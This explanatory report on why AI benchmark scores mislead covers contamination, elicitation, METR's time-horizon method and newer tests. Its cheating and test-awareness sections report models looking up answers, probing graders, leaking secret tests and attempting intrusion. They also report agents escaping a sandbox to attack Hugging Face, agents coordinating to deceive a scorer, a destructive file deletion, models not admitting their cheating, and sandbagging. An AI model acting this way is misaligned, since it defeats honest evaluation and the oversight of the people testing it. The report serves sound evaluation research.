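Contamination means that a model's training data included test items or close variants. This can easily happen by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of web text, including pages where people post and discuss benchmark questions. A model can then recall an answer it could not have worked out.

Testers can detect this by rewriting an item so that the method stays the same but the answer changes. In the AIME problem described earlier, students add up the bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97 and get 70. If a tester changes the numerals to 19 and 99, which mean *b* + 9 and 9*b* + 9 in base *b*, then *b* + 9 must divide 72. The bases are now 15, 27 and 63, and the answer is 105. A model that has learned the method should still succeed, while one that has memorised the original item may answer 70.

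Testers can also write new questions after a model's training ends. If the model scores 95% on 200 old questions and 85% on 200 new ones, the drop is more than three standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The testers must still check that the new questions are no harder, for instance by giving both sets to people.

Errors in an answer key can also help show whether a model has seen the answers. To score 98% on MMLU, a model would have to give many of the wrong answers in the key, most likely because it had seen them.

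Keeping a test private to prevent contamination may not preserve its usefulness. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between 56 benchmarks with public test data and four with private data. With only four private benchmarks, the comparison is weak evidence, and because saturation has other causes, it doesn't show that contamination is harmless. OpenAI found that scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected a model's exposure to the programs its tasks come from.

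Contamination cannot explain all the recent gains. The problems at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad were new, and two companies' AI systems solved all of them. There was also no proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to memorise. But an open problem protects against contamination only until someone publishes the solution, because later models may train on it.

### Training for the format

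Developers can train a model for a test's format even when the questions stay secret. They can produce thousands of practice tasks that resemble a well-known benchmark, and reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever works on tasks of that kind. For instance, answers to AIME problems are always whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model can learn to reject any result that is a fraction. The model does get better at such problems, but its score overstates how well it handles mathematics in other forms.

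It is hard to measure how much this matters. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers' repeated efforts to do well on a fixed target push the top scores together over time, but they acknowledge that their data do not identify the cause. If developers' attention were the main cause, the benchmarks that appear most often in developers' reports should be the most saturated, yet Akhtar and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05. Older tests may have saturated mainly because their authors wrote them for weaker models.

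Changing the answer format does not seem to help much either. The researchers found no meaningful difference between 28 benchmarks with fixed answer options and 31 with open-ended answers.

Comparing a model's scores on different tests of the same skill is a more direct check. The wide gap between Claude Opus 5.5's scores on FrontierSWE and SWE-sweep shows that a model's score on one coding test may be a poor predictor of its score on another. But some or all of the gap could exist because SWE-sweep is harder.

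### Tools, prompts and computing budget

One model can score very differently depending on what the tester gives it. GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 when the software around it, known as scaffolding, preserved its reasoning between moves. The effect extends beyond puzzle games. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on research into more than 30 frontier systems, identifies scaffolding as a key factor in advancing the frontier, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

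Outside testers are especially at risk of failing to draw out a model's full ability because they depend on the developer for access. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, OpenAI supplied the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex, its coding software. It also provided what METR calls a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. A tester with only the public product might have got a lower score.

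Developers have an incentive to report the best result from several set-ups. Comparing that result with a rival's score from a single standard set-up is unfair to the rival.

A larger budget can also push scores so close to a test's maximum that the differences between models become small. Suppose two models solve 60% and 80% of tasks on the first attempt, and each attempt is independent. With four attempts per task, and credit for any success, they would score 97.4% and 99.8%, which shrinks the gap from 20 points to less than three. Real attempts are not independent, because a model fails some tasks every time. GPT-6 Astra rose from 88.0% on SRE-Bench with one attempt to 99.2% with four, short of the 99.98% that independent attempts would have given. At four attempts, a better model could gain at most 0.8 points.

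### Cheating

An agent can also get a high score without doing the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as an action that breaks the rules or goes outside the task's scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. The definition does not require intent to deceive. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. Some models searched the web for the solution instead, or probed the testing software to see whether it would leak the answer. Every model AISI checked for cheating attempted it at least some of the time.

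Looking up an answer during a test has much the same effect as having seen it in training. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information it would not have in a realistic setting. One of its examples comes from SWE-bench Verified.

Cheating can inflate scores substantially. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a study in which the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. Excluding those passes lowered the average to 26.1% and showed that the worst-affected model's score had been about five times too high. The corrected average may be too low, because a model that looked up an answer might have been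 able to find it honestly.

The strictest instructions listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and in some cases the warnings made four models cheat more.

Earlier audits of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, had found much less cheating. NIST detected it in 0.3% of the logs it reviewed, and a study called Meerkat found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The studies differ in what they count, and NIST warns that its tool can miss cases. According to Kouremetis, Anthropic had described Cybench as saturated based on pass rates near 100%, without auditing for cheating. A test can therefore look saturated partly because models have cheated on it.

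Cheating also spoiled METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret grading tests. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. 新智元's Chinese-language account, *OpenAI曝作弊门！GPT-5.6创史上最高作弊率* (2026), reports that estimates of the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 to 270 hours.

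Broken tasks can encourage cheating. AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity task, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. The attempt did no damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a benchmark called ExploitGym escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

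Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is unreliable. In AISI's experiments, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. AISI uses another model to search the transcripts for cheating and has people review them. It believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its published results, but it cannot be certain.

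Some models cheat far more often than others. Gray Swan, an AI safety firm, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a benchmark that measures how often each of 20 models cheats on ordinary tasks. The rates in the table are averages over 25 scenarios, and some of them come from Faisal.

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
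| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too wide to be noise. The rates do not measure how much cheating has inflated any model's score on other benchmarks, because Gray Swan counts some behaviour unrelated to a benchmark's answers. For example, in one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

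In its own tests, AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model is and how much it cheats. It attributes the differences in cheating between models largely to how developers train them. This makes comparisons harder, because testers cannot apply one correction to every model's score.

### Models that suspect a test

Testers also have to consider whether a model would behave the same way outside the test. AISI uses the term "evaluation awareness" for cases where a model recognises that it is being evaluated and changes its behaviour as a result. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) draws on its testing of models before release. In one such test, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

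A model can consider the possibility without believing it, or believe it without acting differently. The obvious way to find out whether the suspicion affects what the model does is to compare runs where it considered the possibility with runs where it did not. A rate of 96% makes this difficult, because the model would not have considered the possibility in only about four of every 100 runs.

Anthropic's audit tried to measure whether test awareness affected the model's behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that signs of test awareness were connected to a specific choice or action. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*,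 cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Whether a model looks better or worse than it is probably depends on the test. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception and aware that it is in a safety test could appear harmless and then behave differently in use. In a test of ability, a model might deliberately do worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' written reasoning. They may therefore miss it in a model that does not write its reasoning down.

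More realistic tests make models less likely to consider that they might be in a test. AISI used Petri, Anthropic's open-source testing tool, to build a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company. Models considered this possibility much less often in the simulation than with Petri alone.

### Which way each problem moves a score

| Cause | Usual effect | When the effect differs |
|---|---|---|
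| Saturation | The stronger model looks weaker than it is, because its lead disappears | Chance can put either of two similar models ahead |
| Wrong answers and broken tasks | Weaker | Stronger, if the model has learned the faulty answers or what the grading tests require |
| Contamination | Stronger | Little effect if the model could have solved the items anyway |
| Training for the format | Stronger than it is on other kinds of task | Little effect if the skill carries over |
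| Elicitation | Weaker, if the tools are poor or the budget is small | Stronger than in ordinary use, if the developer reports its best set-up |
| Cheating | Stronger, if testers miss it | Weaker, if testers count a failure on a task the model could have solved honestly |
| Suspecting a test | Safer than it is, in tests of behaviour | Weaker, if the model holds back in tests of ability |

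## How does the time horizon measure the length of task a model can do?

METR's time horizon for a model is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model is expected to complete about half the time. It puts models from 2019 and 2026 on one scale, which no single exam could do. The scale has no upper limit in principle, but METR can measure only as far as its longest tasks allow, and the best models reached that point in 2026.

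### Timing people

METR draws its tasks from three collections. The shortest are 66 single-step tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. HCAST is a larger set of software tasks that take from about a minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench has a few research engineering problems that METR rates at eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

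To find out how long the tasks take people, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt them as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years' experience on average, and generally get the same instructions as the AI agents. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR collected more than 800 timed attempts totalling 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks.

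METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful ones. For two people, that is the square root of the product of their times, so one hour and four hours give two hours, while the ordinary average would be two and a half. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person, and it suits a method that compares task lengths by ratio.

Some tasks have no usable timings, often because nobody completed them, so METR relies on an expert's estimate instead. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that this applies to 29% of the tasks in the suite METR adopted in January 2026.

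### From runs to a curve

The agent attempts each task six times (eight in the original paper), and each attempt counts as a success or a failure, even if the task has a sliding score. For RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR uses language models, keyword searches and checks by its staff to flag attempts in which the agent may have cheated. Several people then review the flagged attempts and decide their scores.

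Some tasks are near-copies of one another, so METR groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated ones.

METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*)

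Here *t* is the time the task takes a person and *h* is the model's 50% horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in the outer brackets is zero, so the predicted chance of success is σ(0), or one half. The slope β sets how steeply that chance falls as the task doubles in length. Assessors choose the values of *h* and β that make the model's actual results most likely.

For example, a model might have a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the expression is 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2. Since σ(−1.2) is about 0.23, the model should succeed about 23% of the time.

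Solving the formula for a success rate of 80% gives the 80% horizon. σ(*x*) reaches 0.8 when *x* is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, and four hours halved 2.31 times is about 48 minutes. That is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is typical, since METR's paper found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. According to Ord, if the horizon doubles every seven months, a model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length will have a successor that succeeds 80% of the time about 14 months later.

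The logistic curve has a convenient shape, but it doesn't explain why models fail. For a model with a four-hour horizon, the table compares the curve with the rule Ord proposed in 2025, which assumes a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human.

| Human time for the task | Success on the logistic curve (β = 0.6) | Success at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 96% |
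| 1 hour | 77% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 64 hours | 8% | 0.002% |

The curves differ most on tasks much longer than the horizon, where there is the least data to choose between them. The choice of curve matters less for ranking models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both curves to results on a set of mathematical programming problems, and the two fits gave similar horizons and nearly the same ranking of models. The study treats these horizons as summaries of one benchmark, because they depend on which people set the times and which tasks the benchmark contains.

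### What a four-hour horizon does not mean

The horizon describes a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a person. The most common misreading of a four-hour horizon is that the model can work by itself for four hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's answers to common questions. They often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

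A 50% horizon describes average success on tasks of that length, and a model's chance of success can differ widely from one task to another. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole suite. In 83% of the pairings of a model with a task, all the runs had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Rerunning an agent on a task it has failed will therefore often not help.

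METR also warns against concluding that a model with an eight-hour horizon could replace someone who works eight-hour days. METR's test tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, while most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and knowledge built up over months. The human times come from people new to the task. In a test using fixes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better. So a four-hour horizon is closer to what a new freelancer can do in four hours than to what an experienced employee can.

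The number also applies only to the kind of task METR tests. Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original paper, described the method's limits in a note for METR (January 2026). The same procedure gives fairly similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The method does not work at all on some benchmarks. OpenAI found that models were no less likely to succeed at the better-paid jobs in SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, although the pay should roughly reflect the hours involved.

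Some work also needs far more than 50% or even 80% reliability. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, no model could score above 98%, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

### Two versions of the suite

The March 2025 paper used 170 tasks. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, which METR added that April, reached 110 minutes. That is nearly 12 doublings in about six years. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of all the models' horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with an interval from 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon grew at almost the same rate, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because both horizons come from one curve with only two adjustable numbers, not from separate measurements.

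In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the suite to 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring was faulty or they were easy to cheat on. The number of tasks of eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31.

The change raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and lowered the horizon of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The trend became steeper because horizons rose for newer models and fell for older ones.

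A time horizon that doubles every *d* months grows each year by a factor of 2 to the power 12/*d*. A doubling time of seven months gives growth of about 3.3 times a year, and 3.6 months gives about 10 times. The table shows METR's estimates converted in the same way.

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Growth per year | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
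| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times | 89 days | 17 times |

The two suites give similar growth rates since 2019, partly because METR reused its old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Their estimates differ more for recent years, and the gap between growth of 10 and 17 times a year comes largely from the choice of tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Even with the suite fixed, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, or growth of about 5 to 11 times a year.

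### Running out of hard tasks

On 20 February 2026, METR published its first estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, about 14.5 hours, with an interval of 6 to 98 hours. Eleven days later it corrected a mistake in its software, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours (5 to 66).

The mistake was a penalty on steep slopes, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. This tended to lower the 50% horizon for weak models and raise it for strong ones. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, and a curve that falls too slowly from those high success rates reaches 50% at a longer task length.

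Correcting the mistake narrowed the interval, but it was still very wide. METR calculates these intervals by bootstrapping. It draws a random set of task families from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, then does the same for the tasks in each family and the runs of each task. It refits the curve, repeats the process many times, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

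A simplified case shows why that range grows as a model solves more of the suite. Suppose the estimate depended only on ten 16-hour tasks, with the slope fixed at 0.6. A model that solved five of them would have a horizon of 16 hours. Solving six would raise that to about 26 hours, eight to 79 hours, and nine to 203 hours. If the model solved all ten, the estimate would have no upper limit. The sixth success therefore adds about 10 hours, while the ninth adds more than 120. A few lucky draws can push the upper end of the interval very high, while the many shorter tasks the model has solved keep the lower end from dropping as far.

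The real suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there are no data to constrain the curve beyond that length. Adding more long tasks reduces the uncertainty. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate with the original suite and 2.3 times with Time Horizon 1.1, which has more long tasks.

Before Opus 4.6, the LessWrong user shash42 pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* (December 2025) that only 14 tasks covered the range of lengths that mattered most for the newest models, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon a great deal. Most of those tasks involved hacking challenges or training machine learning models. AI developers already work to make their models better at both, so a developer could raise its model's horizon without aiming at METR's test.

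*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that the intervals are too wide for the test to separate models with obviously different abilities. A comparison between two models is somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest, because if METR happens to have chosen easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too high. But Kwa agrees that small gaps mean little, and sees no point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

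METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated. On 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. METR excludes models above that limit when it fits the trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of coding agents and the software business, does the same in its projection. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that models' abilities were getting harder to measure.

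### How far the assumptions matter

In March 2026, Alexander Barry examined METR's modelling choices in a note for METR. He mostly used Opus 4.6, the model closest to the end of the suite. The table shows how Opus 4.6's 50% horizon changes under different analyses.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected estimate | 11 h 59 min |
| Every run on tasks under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 h |
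| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only, and adjusted | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, a better record produces a lower 50% horizon because of how the curve is fitted. The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, but real models occasionally do. Fitting those failures flattens the whole curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without them, the 50% horizon falls by a quarter and the 80% horizon nearly doubles, to more than two hours. METR's 80% figures for recent models are therefore probably too low.

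Barry also tried about ten other ways of relating success to task length. For recent models, the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. METR's practice of giving each model its own slope seems to add more noise than information.

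The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from excluding RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run on two of them, while Opus 4.5 had failed every run on one and succeeded in a quarter of its runs on the other. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Barry thinks the scores are genuine, since Opus 4.6 is especially good at making something run faster or score higher. If so, including five tasks of a kind that suits the model raised its horizon by nearly five hours.

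Errors in the human times are harder to correct. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the length of many of the tasks it lists as longest. If a task rated at 20 hours really takes eight, a model that solves it gets too much credit. To estimate the effect, Barry added more error to the times, measured how much the horizon rose, and extended that relationship back to zero error. This suggested that Opus 4.6's true horizon was 25% to 40% lower than METR's estimate, though Barry could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

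Discarding failed human attempts has the opposite effect. If someone works for ten hours without finishing, the task probably takes longer than ten hours, but the attempt is not counted in the average. METR left these attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimates that accounting for them would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. It is therefore unclear whether METR's published horizons are too high or too low overall.

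### Whether human time measures difficulty for a model

All these adjustments keep the assumption that a task gets harder for models by the same amount each time its human length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 26 models and the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1. They used item response theory, a statistical method used in school testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. In their version, each task has its own difficulty for AI models, and a flexible curve relates that difficulty to human time.

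The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for models. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

This matters most for models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of their revised figures lie outside METR's intervals. For the strongest models, the new and old fits are nearly the same. When the researchers tested their approach by predicting results on task families they had left out of the fit, it did better than the shared-slope curve on all 12 of their measures, but for most individual models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

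Their statistical model also gives each AI model an ability score that does not depend on how long tasks take humans. After rescaling, those scores match METR's published horizons almost exactly (*R*² = 0.996), more closely than the researchers' own corrected horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of models' ability at software tasks even where its times in minutes and hours are inaccurate.

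Nguyen and Fithian point out that nobody knows whether the nearly straight relationship continues past 30 hours. If difficulty levels off again for tasks that take a week, horizons could rise sharply without much change in the models. Horizons could also stall while the models keep improving, if difficulty rises steeply. Adding longer tasks to the suite will not settle this unless someone also checks how difficulty changes with length among them.

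### Why the trend is firmer than any one horizon

Most of these errors would affect all models in roughly the same proportion, and a shared error does not change the doubling time. If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, each point on a logarithmic chart sits one doubling too high, and the line through them has the same slope. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, even though a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth either, and their method does not use release dates.

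A shared error does change the date when models reach a given task length. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so it would move that date by a little over eight months if horizons double every seven months, and by about four months if they double every 3.6 months.

Errors that grow with task length are more serious, because they affect new models more than old ones. A horizon that appears to rise from one hour to eight in a year has an apparent doubling time of four months. If the true final value is 30% lower, at 5.6 hours, the real doubling time is 4.8 months. If the horizon appeared to double every seven months for six years, the same error in the final value would raise the doubling time only to about 7.4 months. The long-run trend is therefore much more reliable than any estimate of the pace over the past year or two.

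METR's results probably include an example of this kind of error. When its researchers applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The people who estimated how long the SWE-bench tasks take had underestimated the times for the easiest tasks most, which made older models look weaker than they were and growth look faster.

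The same thing could happen with the longest tasks in METR's suite, where most task times are estimates. ErnestScribbler also raises the possibility that METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which cannot be tested with the public data. If so, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

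## What do assessors use when models outgrow a test?

When the best models pass almost everything in a test, assessors turn to five main replacements: longer tasks, tasks that need judgment, unsolved problems, fresh versions of old tests, and tests of learning from experience. All five give models room to improve again, but assessors usually lose either cheap automatic scoring or easy comparison with older models.

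| Replacement | Who can score it | How long it may last | Whether results can join older trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | A computer, if the result is checkable | About a year for each tenfold increase in length, at the current pace | Yes, if some models take both old and new tasks and the human times are sound |
| Judgment tasks | Experts | Until models match experts as often as experts match one another | Barely, because there are few tasks and few repeat trials |
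| Unsolved problems | A computer or specialists, who check a proposed solution | Until someone solves each problem | No, because nobody knows how hard the problems are |
| Fresh versions | A computer, as with the old version | Sometimes only months | Yes, if some models take both versions |
| Learning from experience | A computer, using the rules of the game | Unknown, since models have shown little learning so far | No, because the result is a change in score |

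### Longer tasks

On 20 November 2026 METR published a new version of its time-horizon chart. The new version adds tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks frontier models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, credits both figures to The Information.

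A doubling time of 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year, matches the rate from METR's original suite for models released since 2024. The working-week horizon also fits the earlier results. Seven months of growth at this rate from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February would give a horizon of about 46 hours in September, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. The agreement is loose because the estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain and changing the suite can itself change a model's horizon.

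Long tasks are expensive to time. In METR's original study, people succeeded in only about half their attempts at the harder tasks. At that rate, METR would need about six attempts to get three successful timings of a 40-hour task, or 240 hours of paid work if failures take as long as successes. Ten such tasks would take 2,400 hours, nearly as many as the whole original study. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

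Random errors in those estimates tend to average out over many tasks. Alexander Barry estimated that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. If that is right and the errors are independent, the average over 30 tasks would typically be off by only about 20%. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals around METR's earlier horizons by 14%.

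A bias that all the experts share does not cancel out. If they consistently overestimated week-long tasks by a factor of two, models would seem to reach that length 3.6 months early. Assessors can detect such a bias only by timing people on at least some of the long tasks.

The relationship between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for models may also change for longer tasks, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading time horizons alongside diagnostic plots that would show such a change, especially when longer tasks are added to a suite. METR's update, by Kinniment and colleagues, has one appendix on time-horizon diagnostics and another on estimating difficulty and timing people.

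Models that solve some tasks in both the old and new sets link the two parts of the chart. GPT-4 would fail nearly every week-long task, and a late 2026 model passes nearly every short one, so comparing the two sets depends mostly on models released in between.

The update also describes a second measure, the METR Capability Index (MCI). According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a METR research note of 5 December, neither the MCI nor Epoch AI's index shows a sudden change of pace in early 2026, although OpenAI's figures for how well its models predict the company's own code after pretraining do. The note suggests that models also differ in how well they use additional output, and both indices let a model use output flexibly. If that is right, an index can rise because a model has learned to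 reason more effectively at length, even when its pretraining has barely improved, and the index alone cannot separate the two causes.

In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, models rebuild real programs without the source code. This design avoids some of the cost of long tasks because the original program supplies the answers. A computer can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs, so scoring stays automatic even when a model works for weeks. Designers could make the test harder by choosing larger programs.

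However, MirrorCode tests only one kind of long task. The original program fully defines what the new one should do, whereas much of the difficulty in an ordinary software project is deciding what the software should do. A model may also have seen a public program's source code in training. MirrorCode's percentage scores can be added to METR's chart, which uses lengths of time, only if someone estimates how long a person would take to rebuild each program.

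Some tests have no maximum score. In its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. A better model can always try to beat the record, but each gain gets harder as the record approaches what the hardware allows. Equal improvements in skill may therefore produce ever smaller improvements in training time.

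### Tasks that need judgment

Models can succeed at long tasks with checkable results and still make poor decisions when they get no feedback on whether their approach is working. In its June tests of Claude Mythos 5, METR found that the model sometimes misread subtle instructions. On an open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

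METR's November update includes tasks that test this kind of judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Accounts of the results seem to conflict. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and the summary above Faisal's article says that no model cleared the bar. Yet both articles quote METR's description of Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

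Those words contradict the claim that no model cleared the bar. They could still fit the finding that no design was useful, if METR set the bar below its standard for evaluations it would run. On that reading, models have improved in a year from clearly inadequate designs to passable ones that METR still would not use, but two verbal grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time or any other rate.

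In another trial, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had already used LMCA (*Language Model Conceptual Argumentation*), a test of conceptual reasoning, in its September evaluation of Mythos 5.1. LMCA contains more than a thousand arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety, according to *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026).

Epoch AI also judged six models on its own work tasks by the standard it expects of an employee. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met it, even though two of them have the highest scores on Epoch AI's capability index.

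Another test, TASTE, measures judgment about research. A model chooses between two AI safety proposals, and its score is how often it agrees with experts' labels. In August 2026 Baig, Joren and Benton reported in *TASTE* that the best model agreed with the labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

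TASTE's 92 pairs are too few to show that models' research judgment got worse between August and November. A model that guessed would score 50% on average, with a standard error of about five points, so the August result of 60% is less than two standard errors above chance. It was also the best of several scores, and the best of several tends to be a lucky one. If ten models had all guessed independently, the highest score would typically have been about 58%. TASTE therefore provides almost no evidence about how fast models are improving. It does provide good evidence that they lag behind people at this task, because the gap between 60% and 77% is more than three standard errors.

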